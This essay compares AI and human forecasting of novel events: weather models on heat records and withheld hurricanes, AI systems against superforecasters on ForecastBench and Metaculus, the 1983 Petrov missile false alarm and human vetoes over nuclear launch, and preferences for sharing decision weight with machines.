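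A third choice is to keep the AI model and issue warnings at a lower predicted temperature. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) tested roughly this idea in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They converted each forecast into a set of probabilities, based on what had happened after similar forecasts from the same model. After this conversion, forecasts from GraphCast and Fuxi were usually more informative about extremes than those from HRES, including at record levels. The conversion used the same year of weather as the test, so the results show how informative the forecasts could be rather than what a weather service would have achieved with them.

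The fact that errors grow with the size of the record is also weaker evidence of poor extrapolation than it seems. If a model correctly forecasts an average of 38°C, its forecast will be 2 degrees too low on days that reach 40°C and 5 degrees too low on days that reach 43°C. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an ideal forecast of the average would therefore show growing errors.

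### Newer models on records

Zhang and colleagues tested models that give a single forecast. Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, so they can assign some probability to a record even when the average forecast stays below it. Zhang and colleagues expected these systems to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data.

For record heat, at least, AI models seem able to outperform physics-based ones. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European centre's physics-based ensemble on the weather of 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, while 9% to 17% were hotter than all 64 forecasts from WeatherNext 2, a DeepMind system. WeatherNext 2's probabilities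 of a record three days ahead also had a 24% lower mean squared error than the physics-based ensemble's.

A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's rate of such misses to between 9% and 16%. Many of its misses therefore came from a spread of forecasts that was too narrow, a fault that past data can mostly correct. The corrected ensemble still gave less accurate probabilities than the AI systems.

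What counts as a record depends on the dataset. Researchers check global forecasts against reconstructions of the weather, which combine observations with a physics-based model. The two reconstructions that Wessel and colleagues used contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records for 2022, but only 317,000 were in both. Because AI models tend to do best against the reconstruction they learned from, they also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2 kept a smaller advantage of 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. The study covers only temperature and only one year.

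Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on larger and larger records. For heat two days ahead, the AI systems' scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the old record, and 55% to 62% better at a threshold far beyond it. But only 28 cases reached that higher threshold, and most of the improvement came from giving less probability to extremes that did not happen. In those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. Judging forecasts only on extremes that happened favors systems that overpredict them, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Even so, the larger error is a reason not to treat the higher scores as proof that AI predicts the most extreme heat better. The results for wind were mixed, and some AI systems lost their advantage on the largest records at long range.

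### Removing the strongest storms from training

These AI models are trained on weather from the whole world, so a local record can be only mildly new to them. A temperature that is unprecedented in London, for example, may be ordinary in Madrid. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created a stricter test of novelty by controlling an AI model's training data.

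Researchers trained versions of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. Lower pressure at a storm's centre means a stronger storm, so for one version they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms, and a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which in their data meant storms with a pressure below 970 hectopascals.

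The full and control versions followed the storms fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms predicted that the pressure would fall to around 980 hPa and then level off. If the forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Nothing in its output indicated a problem, so this is another confident error that a rule based on the machine's confidence would miss. The usual tests would not have revealed the weakness either, because this version was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather.

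For two other versions of the model, Sun and colleagues removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin, the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions could partly predict Category 5 storms in that basin despite having trained on none there, and for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, their forecasts were about as good as the full model's. The model had apparently learned something about strong tropical storms that did not depend on location.

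This transfer had limits. Every version's training data included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but this did not help with hurricanes. Those storms draw their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while hurricanes draw theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour. Whether a case is novel for a learned model thus seems to depend more on whether the training data included the same mechanism at similar strength than on whether the place or date is new.

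Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, an early model, because it needed little enough computing power to train 25 times. They expect the result to hold for other AI models that learn in the same way, but they did not test any. DeepMind's success with Melissa does not contradict the result, because DeepMind's model was trained on data that included earlier Category 5 storms.

### Extrapolating with a theory

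None of these experiments on records and missing storms included a human forecaster. Where the AI models failed, the better alternative was usually a computer model that solved physical equations. An AI model's failure on novel cases therefore doesn't show that a person should take over. It is a reason to use a method that can extrapolate, which may be a physical theory rather than human intuition.

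A falling ball shows the difference. Suppose a program has recorded how long balls take to fall from heights of up to 20 metres, and answers each question with the most similar past case. Asked about 80 metres, it gives the time for 20 metres, about 2 seconds. The formula for falling bodies,

time = √(2 × height / *g*)

with *g* rounded to 10 metres per second squared, gives √(160 / 10) = 4 seconds, which is about right for a heavy ball. The formula does not need past cases from 80 metres, because gravity works the same way there. It has limits of its own, since it ignores air resistance and would be badly wrong for a feather or a fall of several kilometres. Weather models likewise contain approximations, such as formulas for clouds too small for the grid, and these can fail in conditions that nobody has checked.

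A forecaster's intuition also comes from past weather, and from much less of it than an AI model is trained on. People who extrapolate well from experience generally do so by reasoning about mechanisms, as in the case of the broken leg. When scientists have written the mechanism down as equations, a computer can work through it faster and in more detail. People should have the greatest advantage when the mechanism is understood but nobody has modeled it, or when they have private information.

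Forecasters can also decide which model to rely on. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models side by side. A large disagreement between them would then serve as a warning, as it does between the two sensors on the redesigned 737 MAX. Like the sensors, the models could also fail together, because most AI models still start from an estimate of the current atmosphere produced by a physics-based system. If that estimate misses the core of a strengthening hurricane, both models may forecast too weak a storm, and a forecaster with an aircraft measurement may be the only one with grounds to correct them.

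## Forecasting one-off world events

The AI models that underestimated record-breaking weather had learned only from weather data. Xiong and colleagues also had narrow systems in mind when they argued in 2022 that people cope better with new situations than machines do. A general language model, however, has learned from text about wars, elections and banking crises in many countries, so it can attempt a question nobody has asked before. In forecasting tournaments, participants estimate the probability of events such as a government falling by June or a central bank cutting interest rates at its next meeting. Each event is different, but every question eventually has an answer, so researchers can score people and machines on the same scale.

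### Scoring a probability

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of a rate cut scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the bank cuts and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

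If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can reduce only the first term, by reporting an honest best estimate. The second term is aleatory uncertainty. For an event with a true probability of 70%, it is 0.21, so even a perfect forecaster would average that score. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore comparable only if the questions were equally hard.

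Superforecasters are the people with the best records at forecasting one-off world events. Psychologists found them through tournaments that the US intelligence agencies sponsored in the 2010s. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the psychologists' programme had Brier scores 25% to 70% lower, on more than 400 questions, than those of a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts. The programme outperformed the analysts even though they could use classified information.

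### From clear defeat to rough parity

The best-known comparison of human and machine forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. It uses only questions that are still unresolved when forecasters submit their answers, so no model can have seen the outcome in its training data (*ForecastBench*, 2024). Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from statistics on subjects such as conflicts, the economy and share prices. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and many of these concern one-off events.

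In 2024 superforecasters clearly outperformed every model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and the median forecast from the general public had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year.

The gap has since more or less closed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large in the same direction 41% of the time. AI had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July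 17 AI entries ranked above them on a preliminary table of those questions. Cassi's system also became the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, and the institute itself lists the old baseline as a caveat. The AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the comparison relies on adjusting for difficulty. For market questions, the benchmark subtracts the Brier score of the market price from that of the forecaster. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, gives these results as of August:

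| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI, May 2026 entry | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters, July 2024 | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

The superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 resolved questions. The intervals overlap almost entirely, so the data fit equal performance much better than a lead for either side. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

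People kept their lead for longer in rival contests run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Its review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) covers four quarterly matches between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. The professionals were ahead in all four, most recently in the second quarter of 2025, and they still led individual bots in May 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

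For questions that resolve within a few months, novelty no longer seems a good reason to prefer a human forecaster. But these systems often have help from people. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. That price combines the opinions of many human traders, and the superforecasters saw one too. Of 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi and the superforecasters did so without the correction. In most entries, the AI departed from the market price too often, like a clinician who overrides a good formula.

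The institute also runs baseline models with and without the market price. On an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50, they typically scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. These models also had no access to news, so the result is weak evidence of how well a full forecasting system could do without a market price.

### How a forecasting system works

Most of the leading systems use software to organise the work of one or more general language models. Cassi's system breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, retrieves news and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, removing the search step from one system made its Brier score 3.6 times as high in a live test.

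Good systems also estimate a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 of the last 40 governments to face a no-confidence vote lost it. The system would start at 15%, then adjust for news such as a coalition partner leaving the government. In a survey of bot makers in a 2025 Metaculus tournament, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of the prize winners.

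Averaging deals with noise. Unlike an ordinary statistical program, a language model can give a different answer each time someone runs it. If each forecast has an error variance of *v* and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* forecasts has an error variance of

*v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*)

The variance falls only to 0.84*v* with five runs of one model and a correlation of 0.8, but to 0.52*v* with five different models and a correlation of 0.4. This is why developers combine models from different companies, and why adding a weaker model can help if its mistakes differ from those of the others.

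*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, maintains that language models have worse judgment than people but make up for it with research. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A machine has time to look up many things that a person has to guess. A forecast from superforecasters can also take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one AI company produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars.

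### People and models together

An AI assistant can make people more accurate forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which help from GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, raised accuracy by 24% to 28%. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which an assistant helped even when prompted to be overconfident. Some of the benefit may come from having to think the question through in conversation, though the study did not isolate the cause. These gains count as augmentation because they are measured against people forecasting without help.

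The best evidence of synergy comes from combining forecasts by formula. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, took 4,974 questions that already had a forecast, usually from a market or a human crowd, and added the forecasts of four fairly weak language models. The idea is to move part of the way from the existing forecast towards the model's:

combined forecast = market + *λ* × (model − market)

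Suppose that when the market's forecast is 70% and the model's is 55%, the event happens 65% of the time. The model is off by 10 percentage points and the market by 5, but moving the market's forecast a third of the way towards the model's gives 65%. A worse forecaster can thus improve a better one, provided the market tends to err away from the model's forecast. The outcomes of past questions show how large *λ* should be.

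The best single model had a Brier score 25% higher than the existing forecasts, where lower is better. But combining the models with the existing forecasts gave a score 3.35% lower than those forecasts alone, even after the forecasts were corrected for their past biases (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). On 1,173 later questions the gain was similar, but the confidence interval included zero. The models contributed most where few people had traded or forecast, and almost nothing in the busiest markets. Showing a model the existing forecast first roughly halved the value the model added, so an organisation that wants a second opinion from an AI would do better to ask for it before sharing the existing forecast.

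Combining human and machine forecasts can stop helping when the machine is much more accurate. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and models to predict which of 30 live Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.74 for the best model and between 0.04 and 0.45 for the human evaluators, who were 346 managers and three trained investors. No combination of people and AI beat the best model. However, 30 projects is a small sample and the managers were not selected for forecasting skill, so superforecasters might still make a useful contribution.

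### Rare events and surprises

Equal performance on ordinary tournament questions does not show whether people or machines are better at forecasting rare events. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the intelligence tournaments covered events that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. They expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly.

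ForecastBench includes long shots. About half of its market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, and the average entry compares worst with the market on these questions. This is partly because a forecaster can lose more by straying from an accurate extreme price than anyone can gain by beating it. If an event has a 2% chance and the market price matches, the market's expected Brier score is about 0.02, and nobody can improve on it by more than that. A forecaster who says 20% does worse by 0.18², or about 0.032. The result therefore shows that many AI systems stray too far from sensible prices, but not that people would do better.

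Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, is very hard to check for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unrelated events a 1% chance each. If 1% is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. If the true probability is 2%, that chance is still 13%, so seeing none happen hardly distinguishes the two. The forecaster would need about 400 such questions for a difference of one percentage point to equal two standard errors. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% by the same standard would take about 4,000.

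The Brier score also gives forecasters little incentive to estimate small probabilities accurately. Saying 1% when the truth is 2% worsens the average score by only 0.0001, whereas saying 50% when the truth is 60% worsens it by 0.01. Yet the first mistake halves the estimated danger, which could matter enormously to someone deciding whether to prepare for a pandemic. Tetlock and colleagues suggest a logarithmic score for such questions because it heavily penalizes giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

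Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* recounts that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. This is weak evidence of bad forecasting on its own, since one in 20 events given a 5% chance should happen, but forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. A method that starts from base rates may do badly when the rate is changing, and in this case people and machines made the same mistake.

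More capable models can be worse at anticipating a break in a trend. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the rising part of simulated epidemics and asked for a range of possible later case numbers. The correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy was −0.62, compared with +0.61 when growth before the break was linear. The stronger models recognised exponential growth and extended it too far, so the top of their range was much too high once the epidemic turned. The pattern also appeared in real data on house prices, hyperinflation and measles. In one Brazilian case, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, then gave a median forecast about seven million times too high.

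Yes-or-no questions can hide this failure because they don't measure how far a forecast overshoots. In a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on questions such as whether a treasury would grow, but worse when they had to give a range for its size. However, most of these tests used unlabelled numbers, and telling the models which country's COVID-19 cases the numbers represented reversed the pattern. The study had no human forecasters, so it gives a reason to distrust an AI's long-range extrapolations but doesn't show that people would make better ones.

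### Do probabilities mislead?

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues note in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (2019) that John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes were among those who doubted that a unique event can have a probability. If they were right, a 15% forecast of war is falsely precise whether it comes from a superforecaster or a language model, and under Knightian uncertainty neither forecast should guide the decision.

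The statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb has a more mathematical objection, which concerns extreme outcomes rather than uniqueness. A "war" can kill 200 people or a million, so the probability that one breaks out says little about the harm to expect. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected harm from outcomes above a threshold *K* as

*K* × P(harm > *K*) + ∫ P(harm > *x*) d*x*, for *x* from *K* upwards

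A tournament measures how well forecasters estimate the probability in the first term. Suppose a conflict has a 10% chance of killing more than 1,000 people, which makes the first term 100 deaths. If the chance of exceeding a larger toll is inversely proportional to the cube of that toll, the second term adds 50. If it is inversely proportional to the toll raised to the power 1.1, the second term adds 1,000. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the 10% but differ sevenfold on the expected deaths. Taleb and colleagues hold that wars and pandemics have even heavier tails than this, so the formula gives an infinite average. The real toll cannot exceed the world's population, but any estimate of the average would still depend mostly on the worst cases, about which there is almost no data.

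Tetlock and colleagues reply that nobody can avoid estimating probabilities. A government cannot prepare for every catastrophe someone describes, and choosing which ones to take seriously means judging, at least tacitly, how likely they are. The researchers accept that tournaments do not measure the risk of extreme losses, but think that better forecasts of small events, such as naval skirmishes, could give early warning of large ones.

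The record also suggests that unique events are partly predictable. On their 57 market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, far better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. In the Kickstarter study, whose setting Csaszar and colleagues describe as uncertain in Knight's sense, the best model ranked about 79% of project pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasters seem to make such predictions by placing a new event in loose groups, such as past coups or product launches. These groups are much less uniform than an insurer's, but they are still somewhat informative.

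This evidence covers fairly short periods. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The Metaculus Cup, which AI has now won, covers events only about four months ahead. There is little evidence on forecasts over several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate on 38 questions answered in 2022 and resolved by mid-2025, but this does not show that either group was good. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks that people keep an edge at long range, but capable AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this.

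Decision-makers also need conditional forecasts, which tournaments don't usually score. A finance minister wants to know what will happen to unemployment if the government raises taxes, not just whether unemployment will rise. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions, and its experts believed that the systems still trailed the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead the minister about the effect of raising taxes, because governments often raise them when the economy is already in trouble. The institute's researchers are therefore testing AI forecasts in a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change a single decision and observe its effects.

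## The 1983 Soviet missile alarm

No country has launched nuclear missiles at another nuclear power, so there is no record of how well people or machines recognise such an attack. False alarms have been fairly common, and one of them has become the standard example in arguments for keeping a human in charge. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites signalled that the United States had launched missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm false.

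### The alarm and the evidence for it

The satellites, called Oko ("eye"), watched American missile fields for the heat of rocket engines. Computers processed their data and decided whether to raise an alarm. That night the system reported one launch and then four more, and the warning changed from "launch" to "missile strike". The crew at the command centre south of Moscow checked the equipment and found no fault. Operators looking at the satellite picture saw no missiles, and Petrov told the higher command centre that the alarm was false.

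Podvig (2025) explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear incidents exist, so historians rely on semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. Evidence for the alarm itself does not depend on Petrov's word, because Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made it public in the 1990s. According to Votintsev, a high-level commission found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting. But accounts of what Petrov saw and thought in the control room come mainly from interviews he gave a decade or more later.

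These interviews do not always agree. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian article, points out that Petrov sometimes credited the operators who saw nothing and sometimes said the rules forbade him to use their information. Accounts also differ on whether he held the alarm back. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says he decided not to report the launches, but also that he telephoned army headquarters to report a malfunction. Podvig thinks the computer had already sent the alarm to the General Staff. If so, Petrov was correcting a warning his superiors already had.

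The cloud explanation is a later reconstruction. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that a line from the satellite through a missile base in Montana would have pointed straight at the sun when the alarm sounded. Soviet engineers had chosen a low viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight, but near the equinox, high clouds could act as mirrors at that angle. They call this explanation a guess, but it fits the commission's finding. It also fits the Soviet Union's apparent use, from the next year, of another satellite to watch the same bases from a very different direction.

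### What Petrov could decide

Petrov's job was to assess the satellites' warnings and report them. He had no power to launch missiles. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above him, and only the national leadership could authorise a response. The first step would have been a "preliminary command", which allowed a launch order to pass through the system but did not give one. The General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before seeking the launch order.

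Podvig therefore thinks that popular accounts exaggerate the danger, and that someone would probably have recognised the alarm as false even without Petrov. A Chatham House case study concludes that the incident could very easily have led to nuclear war. It stresses the tension of that month, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Podvig's view seems better supported because it rests on how Soviet forces worked. Still, nobody knows what the leadership would have done if every level had confirmed the attack.

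### Petrov's reasons

Petrov gave several reasons over the years, and a better-designed machine could have used most of them.

| Petrov's reason | Could a program have used it? |
|---|---|
| Five missiles were too few for an American first strike | Yes, by comparing the number with the size of a plausible attack |
| An attack out of the blue was unlikely | Yes, as a starting probability, though someone would have to choose it |
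| Operators saw no missiles in the satellite picture | Yes, if engineers had fed their reports or a separate image analysis into it |
| Radar had not confirmed the launches | Yes, with a link to the radars |
| The system was new, and false alarms were known to happen | Partly, as a higher false-alarm rate |
| The alarm had passed 28 or 29 internal checks with suspicious ease | Probably not, unless its designers had foreseen the fault |

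Petrov's clearest private information was about the machine itself. He was an engineer and, according to Chatham House, had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. When the console rated the alarm's reliability as the highest possible, he became more suspicious, because he doubted that an alarm could be that reliable under those conditions.

The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning of an attack, but ground radars could give only about 15, because they can't detect a missile until it rises above their horizon. In an interview with the news agency TASS, quoted by PIR Center, Petrov said he called his superiors after two minutes. At that point the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real.

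### How likely was an attack?

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change someone's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. The satellites detect 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000. Once the alarm sounds,

probability of attack = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. Over 10 million such nights there would be 100 attacks, 99 of which would set off the alarm, and about 10,000 false alarms. A system that almost never misses an attack can therefore be wrong 99% of the times it reports one.

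If a second sensor has the same error rates, makes mistakes independently of the satellites, and also reports an attack, the probability of an attack rises from 1% to about 91%. If it reports nothing when it should be able to detect the missiles, the probability falls to about 1 in 10,000.

Most of this gain disappears if the sensors share a weakness. Suppose one in ten of the satellites' false alarms has a cause that also triggers a false alarm in the second sensor. Agreement between them then raises the probability only to about 9%. Chatham House reports that other Oko satellites matched the first one's readings that night. If so, this was poor confirmation, because they all had the same design and fed the same warning system.

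The answer also depends on the starting probability of an attack, which neither an officer nor a program can measure, because neither has a set of past attacks to calculate it from. If the tension of 1983 had raised it to 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would mean a 50% chance of attack. Petrov also put the odds at 50-50 when he spoke to the BBC thirty years later.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

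On 9 November 1979, screens at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet strike. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar stations within minutes. Neither source showed any missiles, so the officers cancelled the alert.

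Petrov's most famous reason for doubting the alarm, that a small attack was implausible, would have failed in this case. As Wright (2015) recounts in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the display had every sign of an all-out attack, so an officer who reasoned this way would have had good reason to believe it. Forden similarly argues that if sunlight had produced hundreds of apparent launches in 1983, the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles by mistake.

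The false alarm of 3 June 1980 was easier to recognise. A computer regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles launched, normally 000, and a faulty 46-cent chip apparently changed some of the zeros to 2s. The displays went from 2 missiles to none and then to 200, and different command posts saw different numbers. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors again showed nothing. The fault returned three days later. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some crews started their engines again. It also records that officers did not convene a threat assessment conference, the emergency call they had held on 3 June.

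During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when the aide called back to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive links the call to the November 1979 alarm, but Forden puts that alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so either the date or the hour of the call may be wrong.

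In both years the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so officers could find it by comparing the screens with the sensor data. They did this by following a procedure, which a program could also carry out. In 1983 sunlight caused the satellite system itself to give a false reading, so a view from another angle was much more valuable.

### What the record says about people

In a 1980 memo quoted by Time, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that there would be more false alerts, but that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. Brown's confidence rested on the people who read the data, but their record with false alarms is too short to justify it. Suppose people had faced ten serious false alarms and caught them all. People who fail on 26% of such alarms would still have about a 5% chance of catching ten in a row, so that record could not confidently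 rule out a failure rate of one in four.

Every missile alarm so far has been false, so these cases have tested only whether people would reject a false alarm. An officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have a perfect record. Petrov's success doesn't show whether he would have recognised a real attack.

Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that another officer would have confirmed the attack. According to Chatham House, he was on duty only because a colleague was ill. If both accounts are right, the incident is evidence that an engineer's doubts can be useful, but also that Soviet procedures did not ensure that someone with such doubts would be on duty.

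Podvig describes other Soviet errors that add a little evidence. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised it as a mistake. One failure in 30 is a good result for an alert order, but it would be alarming for people who could launch missiles on their own. In January 1978, a commander showing a radar site to a visiting official ran a training exercise that simulated an attack from China. Headquarters had no warning of the exercise, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army called it off about seven minutes before the supposed missiles were due to land.

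### A check on irreversible decisions

Human control over launches can also be justified even if people are no more accurate than machines. A mistaken launch cannot be undone, but a country that waits too long may still be able to retaliate if its weapons can survive an attack. A person who must approve any launch can therefore be useful despite making many mistakes.

Suppose a machine raises a false alarm once in 1,000 nights, and the person who reviews its alarms wrongly confirms one false alarm in ten. If a launch requires both to agree, a mistaken launch becomes possible only once in 10,000 nights. But the person will also sometimes dismiss a real attack. If the machine detects 99% of real attacks and the person dismisses one in five of those, the pair will recognise only about 79%.

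Whether this is worth it depends on the harms. Launching has the lower expected harm only if

probability of attack × harm of waiting > (1 − probability of attack) × harm of a mistaken launch

If a mistaken launch is 100 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, the probability of attack has to exceed 99% to justify launching. Even the 91% from two agreeing sensors would not be enough. Soviet planners could wait because they expected some weapons to survive. Under the assumptions in a document Podvig cites, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would be left after an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

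This argument supports giving a human only a veto, because someone who could also launch without a warning from the system would add another way to start a war by mistake. Automatic checks, such as another sensor or a rule requiring confirmed explosions before a launch, would also help. A person is most useful for noticing faults that the designers did not foresee, as Petrov apparently did.

The main objection is that a few minutes may not be enough time for a real check. The National Security Archive quotes an estimate that an American president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Forden and colleagues calculated that missiles from a submarine in the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radar first detected them. A leader who sees only the machine's warning in that time has no independent reason to reject it, so the approval becomes a formality.

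When aircraft are about to collide, a shortage of time favours obeying the machine because hesitation can cause the collision. With nuclear weapons, acting too fast is usually more dangerous than acting too slowly, provided that enough of the weapons can survive an attack. A government can therefore give people more time to decide by protecting its forces and communications. Since 2020, however, Russia's written doctrine has allowed nuclear use before any explosion, on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig doubts that Russia prefers this option, but if Russia did move to launching on warning, a false alarm would be much more dangerous.

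### Official commitments

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month, the annual US defence law made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement that humans act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems.

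The US–China statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Petrov had no authority to make. A country could use software in place of every officer who checks missile warnings and still comply, as long as a leader gave the final order. Britain, France and the United States went further in 2022 by committing to human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, which would plausibly include assessing a missile warning. Neither commitment sets a minimum time for the human to decide or lets other countries inspect the systems.

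## Whom people want in charge of a risky decision

People also tend to want a human to lead when the stakes are far lower than in a nuclear launch. For *Preferences for the Decision Weight and Accountability Assignment in Risky Decision-Making*, Xiong, Tsao and Ma (2024) recruited people through social networks to fill in a questionnaire and received 123 valid responses. Two of the three had also worked on the 2022 review that links the roles of human and machine to uncertainty.

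Respondents imagined making a risky decision with an intelligent machine. They divided the decision weight, and then the accountability for the result, between themselves and the machine. The scenarios mentioned shared profits, shared losses, both or neither. The table shows the average percentage respondents gave to the human.

| Scenario mentions | Decision weight, men | Decision weight, women | Accountability, men | Accountability, women |
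|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 64 | 64 | 53 | 57 |
| Profits | 61 | 64 | 65 | 70 |
| Losses | 60 | 66 | 64 | 69 |
| Both | 60 | 66 | 59 for profits, 54 for losses | 64 for profits, 60 for losses |

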